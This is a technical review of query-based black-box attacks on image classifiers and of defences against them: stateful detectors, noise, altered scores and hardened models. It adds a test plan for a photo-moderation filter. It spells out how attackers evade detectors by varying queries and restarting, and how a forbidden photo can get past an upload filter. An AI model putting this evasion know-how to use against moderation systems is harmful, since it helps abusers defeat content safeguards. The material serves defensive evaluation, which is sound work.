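Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack and six older hard-label attacks against a ViT-B-32 protected by the detector Blacklight. They allowed 100 queries per photograph and a perturbation limit of 0.05, and counted an attack as a failure as soon as Blacklight flagged one query. They also tested a version of DPAttack whose queries differ more from one another. The first column of figures comes from their separate test of the same network without the detector.

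| Attack | Success, no detector | Success, Blacklight | Attacks detected | Queries to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | 35.5% | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| RayS | 22% | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Bounce, targeted start | 15.5% | 5% | 95% | 8 |
| HopSkipJump | 10% | 0% | 100% | 9 |
| TtBA | 9% | 0% | 100% | 11 |
| Bounce, random start | 8% | 0% | 100% | 9 |
| DPAttack, fixed version | 44.5% | 22% | 78% | 15.7 |
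| DPAttack, adaptive version | 48% | 24.5% | 76.5% | 20.3 |
| Fixed version, less similar queries | – | 41% | 0% | – |
| Adaptive version, less similar queries | – | 43% | 0% | – |

ADBA and RayS provide the best evidence that a small budget isn't enough to beat Blacklight. Both can succeed within 100 queries on an undefended model, but neither succeeded once against Blacklight. The results for HopSkipJump and TtBA, a hard-label attack from 2025, are weaker evidence because these attacks seldom succeed within 100 queries even without a defence.

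A fast attack can succeed if it finishes before Blacklight finds its first match. The successful Bounce attacks took five queries on average. The unmodified DPAttack succeeded on 22% to 24.5% of photographs, with an average of 11 to 17 queries, and Blacklight caught almost all the other runs. Without a detector, DPAttack succeeds on 17% to 19% of photographs within 20 queries and on 30% within 50. Blacklight therefore had roughly the same effect as limiting the attacker to between 20 and 50 queries instead of 100.

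Making the queries less similar recovered most of what Blacklight had prevented. For the fixed version, speed alone accounts for 22 of the 44.5 percentage points that the attack achieves without a detector. Varied queries recovered another 19, and the remaining 3.5 were lost. For the adaptive version, speed accounts for 24.5 points, varied queries recovered 18.5, and 5 were lost. Speed and variety contributed about equally in this test.

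This comparison is fairly well controlled, because the attack and the budget stay the same. Comparing DPAttack with ADBA is much less controlled, because they also differ in starting pattern and step size. Blacklight caught ADBA on the second query and took far longer to catch DPAttack on the same budget. The test also covers only one network and 200 photographs, so the small difference between 41% and 44.5% could be chance. Liu and colleagues tested their own attack, and said they planned to share their analysis with Blacklight's designers when they published it.

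They describe Blacklight's settings as a threshold of 25 and a window of 50, which a reader could mistake for 25 suspicious queries among the last 50. In Li and colleagues' paper, the threshold is a number of shared hashes and the window is the length of each strip of pixel values, so one matching pair of queries is still enough to flag an attack.

### How the number of queries and their similarity combine

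Blacklight compares each query with all the earlier ones it has stored, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of queries. An attack with B queries produces B(B − 1)/2 pairs: 4,950 for 100 queries, 44,850 for 300 and 499,500 for 1,000. If each pair has the same chance q of matching, independently of the others, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − q)^(B(B − 1)/2).

When the queries are near-copies, q is close to 1 and Blacklight detects the attack almost immediately, however many queries the attacker can make. Detection depends heavily on the number of queries when q is very small.

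In the test of the adaptive version of DPAttack, which varies its queries, about 114 of the 200 attacks failed and used all 100 queries. That gives roughly 560,000 pairs of queries without a match. By the usual 95% bound, q could still be as high as one in 190,000. At that rate, Blacklight would detect about 3% of attacks with 100 queries, 21% with 300 and 93% with 1,000. These figures are rough because the pairs aren't independent, but they show why a 0% detection rate at 100 queries can't be assumed to hold for longer attacks.

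Liu and colleagues report one longer attack that Blacklight never detected. The Certifiable Attack, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, looks for a range of randomly varied images that fool the model, so its queries differ from one another by design. It averaged 603 queries against a ResNet-18 and succeeded every time. DPAttack also succeeded every time without being detected, using an average of 16 queries.

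Both attacks changed the pictures substantially in that test. Their average L2 distances of 31 to 33 correspond to about 21 steps per colour value on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, whereas the usual limit of 0.05 allows at most about 13. The result shows that a long attack can evade Blacklight when visible changes to the final image are allowed, but not that it could do so within that limit.

The table puts the Blacklight results side by side.

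| | Similar queries | Less similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 queries | ADBA: always detected, 0% success | DPAttack: never detected, 41% to 43% success |
| Hundreds or thousands of queries | HopSkipJump: always detected, 0% success | Certifiable Attack: never detected, 100% success with larger changes |

In Li and colleagues' own analysis, the chance that two pictures match falls steeply as more of their hashes differ. A moderate increase in variety among the queries can therefore take Blacklight from near-certain detection to almost none.

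### Earlier adaptive attacks

Researchers have tested detectors against attackers who try to hide since the first detector appeared. In its designers' tests, Stateful Detection withstood an attack that altered its queries at random to disguise their similarity. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against hypothetical attackers who could measure the gradient perfectly and therefore needed very few queries. It detected all the attacks of one kind and 81% of another.

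In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues published *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure against Black-box Attacks*. Their method, OARS, uses the detector's early responses to learn which queries it accepts, then adjusts an ordinary attack to send queries of that kind. It raised attack success against several detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%, within what they called reasonable query budgets.

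GWAD, Query Provenance Analysis and AdvQDet were developed in response to OARS, and their designers reported that each detector held its success rate to 0%. Ali and colleagues repeated the test on the last two with 700 queries per run. OARS never succeeded against AdvQDet, even after five runs. Against Query Provenance Analysis, it succeeded on only 4% of photographs after one run and 7% after five. AdvQDet answered only the first three queries, which OARS had used to choose its settings. An attack that has to study the detector first is at a disadvantage when it gets so few answers.

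### Three newer detectors

Ali and colleagues then tried other attacks on the same three detectors. Their attacker can see the model's scores, so the detectors may do better at a service that returns only labels. They tested Query Provenance Analysis and AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet photographs, again allowing 700 queries per run. They tested GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, allowing up to 8,000 queries on each.

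**GWAD** failed even when the attacker didn't vary the queries. The standard Square Attack succeeded on 99.8% of pictures at a limit of 0.05, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the attack's queries. GWAD checks for known patterns in the changes between queries, so near-identical pictures alone don't trigger it.

The 99.8% figure overstates the failure by the standard of GWAD's designers, who limited the total change to a picture. Only 14.9% of pictures yielded an adversarial image within that limit. With a pixel limit of 0.01 instead, 63.7% did, which is the fairer figure. Shortening GWAD's history from 256 queries to 16 raised the share of flagged queries to between 36% and 42%, but the attacker still got most of the answers and succeeded almost as often.

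Query Provenance Analysis has trouble with attacks that succeed quickly and with varied queries. In one run, the standard Square Attack succeeded on 32.5% of photographs even though the detector flagged 98.1% of the queries. The attacker therefore got about 13 answers from 700 queries, close to the 17.8 queries that the detector's designers reported before first detection. Square Attack often needs no more than that, and the detector can't act until it has more than 15 related pictures. The attacker would probably have done almost as well with 50 queries as with 700.

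A version of Square Attack with less similar queries raised the success rate to 59.5% and lowered the share of flagged queries to 17%. Some of the improvement may come from the larger changes this version makes at each step rather than from avoiding detection. Ali and colleagues don't report how it performs without a detector.

They also found that Square Attack succeeded on only 1% of photographs under L2 limits of 0.5 and 1, and concluded that the choice of norm matters greatly. But if those limits are in the usual units, they allow an average change of less than one step per colour value. Few attacks would succeed under such a limit even without a detector.

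**AdvQDet** was much harder to evade. It still flagged 99.7% of the queries from the more varied Square Attack, so the attacker got two answers per run. The attack succeeded on 14% of photographs. Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, which varies the queries in a different way. AdvQDet flagged only 40.6% of DazzlePatch's queries in the first run, so the attacker got about 416 answers. This attack succeeded on 21% of photographs.

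Whether two pictures count as alike depends on how the detector compares them. In another test, Ali and colleagues varied the queries in a way that changed many pixel values but little of what AdvQDet's encoder responds to. The detector flagged 99.6% of the queries, and the attack's success rate fell to 5%. Liu and colleagues tested their varied queries only on Blacklight, which compares pixel values, so their result may not apply to AdvQDet.

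Making the queries less alike got the attacker more answers, but it also made each answer much less useful. On an undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack's median success took 11 queries, whereas DazzlePatch had about 416 answers per photograph and still failed on four out of five. DPAttack, by contrast, lost very little by varying its queries against Blacklight.

### Total queries across restarts

Ali and colleagues used many runs to reach each of their higher success rates against AdvQDet (39%, 54% and 75.5%). After each run, the attacker waits for the detector to clear its history, then retries the photographs on which the attack hasn't yet succeeded, using a different random starting point. A photograph counts as a success if the attack works on it in any run.

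| Detector | Limit in the last run | Runs | Most queries per image | Varied Square Attack | DazzlePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Provenance Analysis | 0.05 | 1 | 700 | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 0.05 | 5 | 3,500 | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 0.07 | 10 | 7,000 | 88% | 77% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 0.09 | 15 | 10,500 | 96% | 87.5% |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 1 | 700 | 14% | 21% |
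| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 5 | 3,500 | 23% | 34.5% |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 10 | 7,000 | 24.5% | 39% |
| AdvQDet | 0.07 | 16 | 11,200 | 31% | 54% |
| AdvQDet | 0.09 | 22 | 15,400 | 49% | 75.5% |

Reaching 39% therefore took nine restarts and up to 7,000 queries per photograph. Reaching 54% took 15 restarts and up to 11,200 queries, and reaching 75.5% took 21 restarts and up to 15,400. The last two totals exceed the 10,000 queries that researchers usually allow. Only the 21% from the first run applies to an attacker with a small budget, and even that run took 700 queries.

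Ali and colleagues raised the perturbation limit when progress stalled, so the 54% at 0.07 and the 75.5% at 0.09 include successes at lower limits. Of the 75.5%, 39 percentage points came from runs at 0.05, 15 from runs at 0.07 and 21.5 from runs at 0.09. The first run at 0.09 succeeded on 20 of the 92 photographs that remained. An attacker who could use the larger limit from the start might need fewer runs.

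Restarts also become less productive. Assuming every run uses all 700 queries, attacks on AdvQDet took about 3,300 queries per success on the first run and about 12,700 per success over the first ten runs combined. An attacker with many photographs would do better to try each one once.

The varied Square Attack used restarts differently. The attacker got two answers per run, or only about 44 per photograph over 22 runs, yet by the end had fooled the system on 49% of the photographs. It succeeded by making fresh guesses, helped by the larger limits in later runs.

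How long repeated runs take depends on how long the detector keeps past queries. Query Provenance Analysis clears its history every day, so 15 runs would take two weeks, far less than its designers' estimate of 333 days. AdvQDet has no fixed schedule for clearing its history. Its designers estimate that storing 100 million queries takes about 95 gigabytes, and a service that receives a million pictures a day would take 100 days to reach that number. If the service can search that many quickly enough, the nine resets behind the 39% figure would take about two and a half years, while the 21% from the first run requires no waiting.

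### Why a stricter threshold is a limited answer

A defender could respond to varied queries by flagging pictures that are less alike, but this would raise more false alarms. AdvQDet already raises many on some kinds of pictures, which limits how far its threshold can be loosened. Ali and colleagues found that, at its usual threshold, it raised false alarms on 58% of great white shark photographs, 30% of grey whales and 6% of lemons. On a set of skin photographs, it mistook 97% of the pictures of one cancer for copies of pictures without cancer. Because AdvQDet returns the stored answer for the matching picture, a false alarm can also give an ordinary user the wrong diagnosis. Retraining part of the encoder on the pictures that a service actually handles might reduce false alarms, and random cropping can strengthen the detector without changing its threshold.

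## Noise, altered scores and hardened models at small budgets

Detectors limit how many answers an attacker gets, while noise and altered scores make each answer less useful, and hardening leaves fewer adversarial images to find. In published tests, noise and altered scores stopped many long score-based attacks, but noise was much less effective against attacks of about 100 queries. Altered scores have no effect on attackers who use only the label. Hardened models protect at any query budget, but they make more mistakes on ordinary images.

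### How noise costs the attacker queries

A score-based attacker decides whether to keep a change by comparing two scores. If the service adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each score, the attacker can send the same picture n times and average the results, but this reduces the noise only to σ/√n. Halving the noise takes four times as many queries, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

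The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ·√(2/n). If the true difference Δ is twice that, the attacker will judge correctly which picture is better about 98% of the time. The number of queries this takes, for both pictures together, is

2n = 16σ²/Δ².

If the noise has σ = 0.05 and the true scores of two pictures differ by 0.01, the attacker must query each picture 200 times, or 400 queries for one comparison. Four queries are enough if the scores differ by 0.1.

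| True difference | Queries per reliable comparison | Comparisons with 300 queries | Comparisons with 10,000 queries | Correct with one query per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 0 | 25 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 18 | 625 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 75 | 2,500 | 92% |

An attacker who makes small changes and has only 300 queries can't average out the noise well enough to complete one reliable comparison, so noise can hinder this attacker more than one with 10,000 queries. The defender loses this advantage if the attack takes large steps. An attacker can also skip the averaging and accept some wrong decisions, as the standard Square Attack does. When a step changes the score by 0.1, a single query per picture gives the right decision 92% of the time.

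Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh random noise to the pixels of every incoming picture. They showed that the defence's strength depends on the ratio of its noise to the size of the attacker's test steps. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-estimating attack NES almost never failed when its test steps were as large as the noise. Qin and colleagues therefore considered Byun, Go and Kim (2021) too optimistic in reporting, in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based*, that even a small amount of noise neutralises most query attacks.

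The attacker can't enlarge the steps indefinitely, because large steps give a poorer estimate of the gradient. On ImageNet, increasing NES's steps from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

### Results at 100 and 2,500 queries

In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) made the clearest comparison of small and large budgets, though it is now several years old. They measured how many pictures a model still classified correctly after 100 and 2,500 queries of Square Attack. They tested random noise, a hardened model and their own defence, which alters the returned scores. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

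| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | 100 queries | 2,500 queries | ImageNet, no attack | 100 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% | 77.1% | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| Random noise | 91.1% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 75.3% | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| Altered scores | 94.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 77.2% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Hardened model | 87.0% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 66.3% | 59.2% | 51.1% |

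On ImageNet pictures that the undefended model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 32% of the time within 100 queries and 88% within 2,500. Noise reduced these figures to 22% and 33%, so it prevented less than a third of the short attack's successes but almost two-thirds of the long one's. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where noise prevented 43% of the short attack's successes and 54% of the long one's.

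Noise probably does less against the short attack because Square Attack begins with stripes across the whole picture and then tries large squares. These produce large differences in the score, and some pictures need little more to change label. Noise protects the pictures that take thousands of small steps.

Noise made some other attacks more successful at 100 queries. NES, a slow attack, left the undefended ImageNet model's accuracy unchanged at 77.1% after 100 queries. With noise, the model's accuracy was 75.3% before the attack and 71.3% after it. The noisy model also did worse than the undefended one against two of the other four attacks. This is probably because each query gives a noisy model another chance to make a random mistake, which the test counts as a successful attack.

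Whether a single wrong answer matters depends on the service. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, count an attack as successful if the noisy model gets the picture wrong on average. But someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past an upload filter needs only one wrong answer, and each upload to a noisy filter is another chance to get it.

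### What averaging and larger steps achieve

Qin and colleagues also let the attacker adjust the step size and the number of repeats to suit the defence. With a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, Square Attack then succeeded on 90% of ImageNet photographs against a ResNet-50 with noise of 0.02, using an average of 82 queries. Without noise, it succeeded on all of them, using an average of 77.

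The successful attacks averaged 82 queries, so at most 27% of them can have taken 300 or more. The attack must therefore have succeeded on at least 65% of all photographs within 300 queries, despite the noise.

Averaging can help even when the total number of queries is fixed. In another of their ImageNet tests, with a cap of 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate rose from 65% with single queries to 80% with five repeats and 83% with ten. NES did slightly worse with repeats because it could take fewer steps.

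Nguyen and colleagues tested averaging with only 1,000 queries. Their defence adds noise to the network's internal calculations rather than to the picture. Noise in the deeper layers can disturb the attacker's comparisons more for the same loss of ordinary accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries.

| Attack and type of noise | Single queries | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
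|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, noise in the picture | 52.9% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Square Attack, noise inside the network | 54.5% | 45.1% | 37.3% |
| SignHunter, noise in the picture | 29.9% | 17.6% | 21.1% |
| SignHunter, noise inside the network | 35.1% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

For Square Attack, 100 fairly reliable steps worked better than 1,000 unreliable ones. SignHunter, which flips the signs of blocks in its pattern and keeps the flips that help, did best with five repeats. With a budget of 300 queries, ten repeats would leave only 30 steps, so the best number of repeats is probably lower. It can only be found by testing several settings at the chosen budget.

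Larger steps also helped the attacker at 1,000 queries. On another CIFAR-10 network, VGG-19, Nguyen and colleagues increased the size of Square Attack's first squares from a tenth of the picture to three-tenths. This lowered accuracy under attack from 47.4% to 27.0% with noise in the picture, and from 65.8% to 54.9% with noise inside the network.

Some attacks improved little with more queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise inside the network, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 51.3% after 1,000 queries and 49.3% after 10,000. NES reduced it to 65.6% after 1,000 and 40.6% after 10,000. A test that stops at 1,000 queries would therefore wrongly rank SignHunter as the stronger attack for an attacker who can make 10,000.

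### Altering the scores

The defence in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* leaves the picture and the network alone and changes the scores just before the service returns them. It works on the margin, the gap between the top two raw scores:

1. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals, by default 6 units long.
2. Within each interval, it reverses the order. In the lowest interval, a true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 1 becomes 5.
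3. It adjusts the scores so that the stated confidence is accurate on average.

An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2, and so discards a useful change. The top label stays the same because the reported margin never becomes negative.

In the earlier table, accuracy hardly falls between 100 and 2,500 queries because nearly all the successful attacks finished within the first 100. By then, 14% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 18% of ImageNet pictures had already lost their correct label. The defence therefore stops an attacker who has to make gradual progress, but not one whose first few large changes cross the decision boundary.

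This defence is also easy to defeat once the attacker suspects how it works. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker keep changes that appeared to weaken the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a smooth wave. It kept at least 76.4% accuracy against the same tactics.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated the second version too. Their attacker reverses direction after 23 steps without progress. On one ImageNet network, RegNet-Y, reversing reduced accuracy after 2,500 queries from 61.7% to 41.5%. An attacker with 100 queries could reverse at most four times, so the tactic probably helps short attacks less.

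### Dashed Line Defense

The defence that Fu and colleagues propose also reports a false margin and keeps the top label. It cuts each interval into narrow strips and switches between two rules from one strip to the next. With their default settings, the rules in the lowest interval are

reported margin = 1.8 + 0.7 × true margin, or

reported margin = 1.8 − 0.3 × true margin.

A true margin of 4.0 falls in a strip that uses the second rule, so the service reports 0.60. At 3.9 the first rule applies and it reports 4.53, and at 3.8 it reports 0.66. To an attacker who has reached 4.0, every further reduction in the true margin within the interval looks like an increase. Reversing direction doesn't help, because the attacker then gets stuck on the other rule.

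Fu and colleagues tested it with four versions of Square Attack. The first was the standard attack, and the second reversed direction as described above. The third accepted apparently worse changes half the time, and the fourth, simulated annealing, accepted them often at first and more rarely later. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the most successful of the four, with 2,500 queries and a limit of 0.05. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each undefended model had classified correctly.

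| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| Altered scores, first version | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| Altered scores, second version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Simulated annealing was the most successful against Dashed Line Defense. None of the four versions averages repeated answers, the usual way to counter random noise, so the noise defence is probably weaker than its row suggests.

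With 1,500 queries and an L2 limit of 10, Dashed Line Defense kept between 70.6% and 81.5% accuracy. These figures don't show the effect of a smaller budget, because the type of limit also changed. The 2,500-query results imply that, with 300 queries, the same four attacks would succeed on at most 39% of photographs on WideResNet-50.

An attack planned for 300 queries could do better, though. After 300 steps, the simulated annealing in this test still accepts a change that looks worse by 4 units about two times in three, unless it has restarted its cooling schedule. The search is still almost random at that point, so a faster schedule might suit a short attack.

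The mathematical guarantee is also weakest for short attacks. Fu and colleagues prove that, when the defence picks between the two rules at random, the standard attack succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries. Here p is the chance of the first rule, τ is the length of an interval, and ε is the most that one step can change the margin. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the bound is 3% if a step can change the margin by at most 1, but 50% if it can change it by 3. The proof also assumes that the photograph starts with a margin of at least τ. Many photographs that fall to short attacks probably start with less.

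The version Fu and colleagues recommend doesn't choose between its two rules at random, because an attacker could expose both by repeating a query about five times. But each reported margin then corresponds to only one true margin, so an attacker who learned the interval length and the two rules could calculate the true margins. Fu and colleagues didn't test this attack. An operator should at least avoid the published default settings.

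Ordinary users lose some information too. A true margin of 4.0 means the model assigns the top class about 55 times the probability of the next, while the reported margin of 0.60 implies less than twice the probability. This matters if customers use the confidence scores to decide which pictures a person should check.

### Attackers who use only the label

These score changes don't affect a hard-label attack, because they never change the top label and so the attacker gets the same answers as without the defence. Fu and colleagues state that their defence "neither helps nor harms" in this setting.

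Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the older method of altering scores did not protect a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 against SignFlip, an attack that uses only labels. Accuracy after the attack was 20.5% on the undefended model and 20.4% on the one with altered scores. Noise did help, because it can change the label of a picture near the decision boundary. Accuracy was 85.5% with noise added to the picture and 82.5% with noise added inside the network. However, they also found that RayS, another label-only attack, did better than the score-based attacks even against defended models.

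Hard-label attacks usually took thousands of queries in 2022, so Chen and colleagues could reasonably set them aside, but untargeted ones can now succeed within a few hundred. DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 83.5% of photographs within 300 queries using only labels, so altering the scores would not have changed that figure. Altering scores is therefore useful mainly where the score-based attack is clearly stronger than the best hard-label one, as may still be true of targeted attacks. Nobody appears to have tested DPAttack against random noise.

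### Hardened models

Adversarial training changes the decision boundary itself, so it works against both kinds of attacker. A query attack can succeed only on photographs that still have an adversarial version within the limit, so the share of such photographs is its maximum success rate, however many queries it makes. Strong white-box attacks give a good estimate of that share, although they can miss some adversarial images.

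Liu and colleagues tested their hard-label attacks on two hardened networks, using up to 1,000 queries per picture. The median covers only the successful attacks.

| Attack | ImageNet, success | Median queries | CIFAR-10, success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 10.5% | 149 | 4.5% | 140 |
| RayS | 44.5% | 91 | 20.5% | 222 |
| ADBA | 45.0% | 58 | 20.0% | 101 |
| DPAttack, fixed version | 50.5% | 73 | 22.5% | 143 |
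| DPAttack, adaptive version | 48.5% | 90 | 21.0% | 83 |

On an undefended ResNet-50, both versions of DPAttack succeeded on more than 95% of ImageNet photographs with the same number of queries, so hardening prevented about half of the successes. DPAttack also lost its speed advantage over ADBA. Its median was at most 44 queries against ADBA's 97 on the undefended network, but at least 73 against ADBA's 58 on the hardened ImageNet network. DPAttack's success rate on the hardened network was 3.5 to 5.5 points higher than ADBA's, but with 200 photographs this difference could be due to chance.

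The attacks that still succeed often do so quickly. Half of the fixed version's successes on ImageNet took no more than 73 queries, so the attack succeeded on about a quarter of all photographs within 73 queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on about 11% of images within 143 queries. On hardened models, the adaptive version takes about 25 queries to choose its block size, instead of the usual 15.

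A hardened model can still force attacks to use many more queries when the changes to the image exceed the limit it was trained for. Qin and colleagues attacked a hardened ImageNet ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, about three times the usual 4/255. Square Attack still succeeded on 84% of photographs, but it took an average of 1,109 queries, compared with 77 on the undefended model. A cap of a few hundred queries would have stopped many of the attacks on the hardened model but would do little to protect the undefended one.

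Djilani and colleagues found that models which resist strong white-box attacks also tend to resist black-box ones. A defender can therefore use public white-box rankings to choose a model. But the newest hardened models gave little more protection against black-box attacks than older ones, and within one family of defences, a larger network made little difference.

The ImageNet tests by Djilani and colleagues also cover attackers who need only a few queries because they have their own models. Against the most robust targets, the BASES attack succeeded on 1.26% of images when the attacker's models were ordinary and on 12.55% when they were hardened. Across all attacks and targets, switching the attacker's models to hardened ones raised success by an average of 6.49 percentage points. An operator who tests a hardened model only with images prepared on ordinary models will overestimate its safety.

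The main drawback of hardening is lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the 2022 comparison, the hardened ImageNet model classified 66.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the undefended one classified 77.1% correctly. After a 100-query Square Attack, the hardened model was ahead by only 7 points. On those figures, it would be more accurate overall only if more than about 60% of pictures came from such attacks. For 2,500-query attacks, the threshold is about 20%. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but for a filter that blocks dangerous material, one successful attack may matter far more than several mislabelled harmless pictures.

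### Combining defences

Noise works better on a hardened model, partly because it can tolerate more noise without losing much accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that after 1,000 queries of Square Attack, a small CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 32.5% with hardening alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both. Qin and colleagues found a smaller gain on ImageNet, where adding noise to a hardened model reduced Square Attack's success from 84% to 61% with up to 10,000 queries.

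Noise and detectors also compensate for each other's weaknesses. To average out noise, the attacker has to send the same picture several times, and identical pictures are the easiest for a detector to match. Repeating a query doesn't help against AdvQDet, because the service returns the stored answer. If the attacker varies the pictures to avoid detection, it becomes harder to tell whether a change in the score comes from the noise or from the variation.

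Random cropping is another way to add noise. The service crops each picture slightly differently before classifying it, so the attacker's changes don't reach the network in quite the same position each time. Ali and colleagues report that combining random cropping with a detector reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. This probably means percentage points, since they tested 200 photographs and every success rate was a multiple of 0.5. From a success rate of 54%, a cut of 26.5 points would leave 27.5%, but a relative cut of 26.5% would leave about 40%. This was the largest reduction they found, so an operator shouldn't expect the same from every attack.

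## Setting up and testing a defence for a chosen budget

An operator who combines a detector with noise or a hardened model still has to find out how well the combination works against its own attackers. It can't rely on published tests for this, because researchers choose an attacker to suit their own question. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can send millions of queries from many accounts, and a defender who clears the detector's memory every day or two. Ali and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the model's scores and is allowed 700 to 8,000 queries per run, depending on the test. Neither matches the attacker facing a photo-moderation service that returns only "published" or "blocked" and closes accounts after ten blocked uploads. The operator should first write down which attacker the defence has to stop.

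### The threat model on one page

The last column fills in the template for the moderation service, using the budget estimated earlier for an attacker with ten accounts.

| Item | What to write down | Photo-moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Everything an answer reveals | "Published" or "blocked", no scores |
| Budget per image | Total queries, and how many of them the service may penalise | 400 uploads, at most 100 of them blocked |
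| Total budget | The sum over all accounts and restarts | The same 400 from ten accounts; second test with 4,000 uploads, 1,000 of them blocked |
| Perturbation limit | The largest change that still serves the attacker | 32/255 per colour value; second test at 8/255 |
| Attacker's goal | Which wrong answer counts as success | The filter publishes one particular forbidden photograph |
| Prior knowledge | Models, data and facts about the defence | Owns a similar public classifier; knows the type of detector but not its secret values |

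Restarts add little to this attacker's budget. The attacker can wait until the detector discards its records of old uploads, but waiting doesn't reopen closed accounts, so the limit of 100 blocked uploads applies to all restarts combined. On a service without penalties, each restart would give the attacker a new budget.

The entry for prior knowledge should separate what the attacker might learn from what the defender can keep secret. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with and without its secret random pattern. Without the pattern, attackers who worked out the detector's settings succeeded on up to 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They never succeeded when it was on, even if Li and colleagues told them the settings. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports an attack that evaded Blacklight with the pattern on, but gives no success rate.

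### The test in order

1. Collect about 400 forbidden pictures that the classifier blocks. With that many, a measured success rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two points either way.
2. Run each attack with no defence, then against each defence alone, then against the combination. An attack that fails on the undefended model says nothing about the defence.
3. For every picture, record the number of queries at the first success. From these records, work out the success rate at 0, 10, 50, 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Zero means that the attacker submits a finished picture without any exploratory queries.
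4. Use the strongest attack for each range of budgets, and plan separate runs for short and long attacks, because an attack set up for 10,000 queries may waste its first 300.
5. Repeat the test with an attack designed for this particular defence. Then let the attacker restart whenever the detector forgets, and count the queries from all the runs together.
6. Record how many answers the attacker got before the defence first acted, how many in total, and how many uploads the service blocked.
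7. Send at least a full day of ordinary uploads through the detector at the same settings, and count the alarms.

The next table suggests which attacks to start with.

| Queries | Service returns scores | Service returns a label or a yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transfer from both ordinary and hardened models | The same |
| 10 | Square Attack, BASES | DPAttack, fixed version |
| 50 to 300 | Square Attack | DPAttack, adaptive version; RayS with fewer blocked queries |
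| 1,000 | Square Attack, with repeats if the service adds noise | The same two, with restarts |
| 10,000 | Square Attack, RIBA | The same two, plus HopSkipJump |

The moderation service should run both DPAttack and the modified RayS. The original tests of DPAttack used classifiers with many labels, not a filter with two answers, and the attack does nothing to avoid blocked uploads.

Small tests can make a defence look better than it is. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection* stopped an adaptive attack on all 20 pictures from each dataset, but that result is consistent with the attack succeeding up to 14% of the time. Testing at a single budget can also mislead. Ali and colleagues combined the detector AdvQDet with random cropping, which reduced their attack's success rate from 21% to 11% in one run of 700 queries. When they gave the attack 5,000 queries and adjusted its settings,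 its success rate rose to 17%.

Ali and colleagues also propose five checks for any stateful detector:

- measure its false alarms;
- test it under the L-infinity limit;
- let the attacker restart;
- try several realistic perturbation limits;
- use an attack designed to avoid detection.

The procedure above includes all five. It adds the success rate at each budget, which Ali and colleagues don't report, so their results don't show how many successes came within the first 50 queries. It also adds attacks that use only labels, which they leave for future work, and transfer attacks, which they say nobody has tested systematically against stateful detectors. For a moderation service, the L-infinity check is useful but not enough, because a cropped or blurred picture may pass the filter while exceeding any pixel limit.

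### Why acting early causes false alarms

A detector can act sooner if it accepts looser matches between pictures, but then it also flags more innocent users. Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on this trade-off in 2023. Their detector turns each picture into a list of numbers and flags two pictures whose lists are close enough. Suppose that ordinary pictures are a distance M apart on average, and that the detector may raise false alarms on a share a of ordinary pairs. The detector can then catch an attack query only if its distance from the earlier picture is at most

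(K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − a).

When the detector turns two pictures into lists of numbers, it stretches the distance between them by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. A lower false-alarm rate makes the expression smaller, so the detector can catch fewer attack queries. Attackers who spread their queries more widely also push more of them past the limit.

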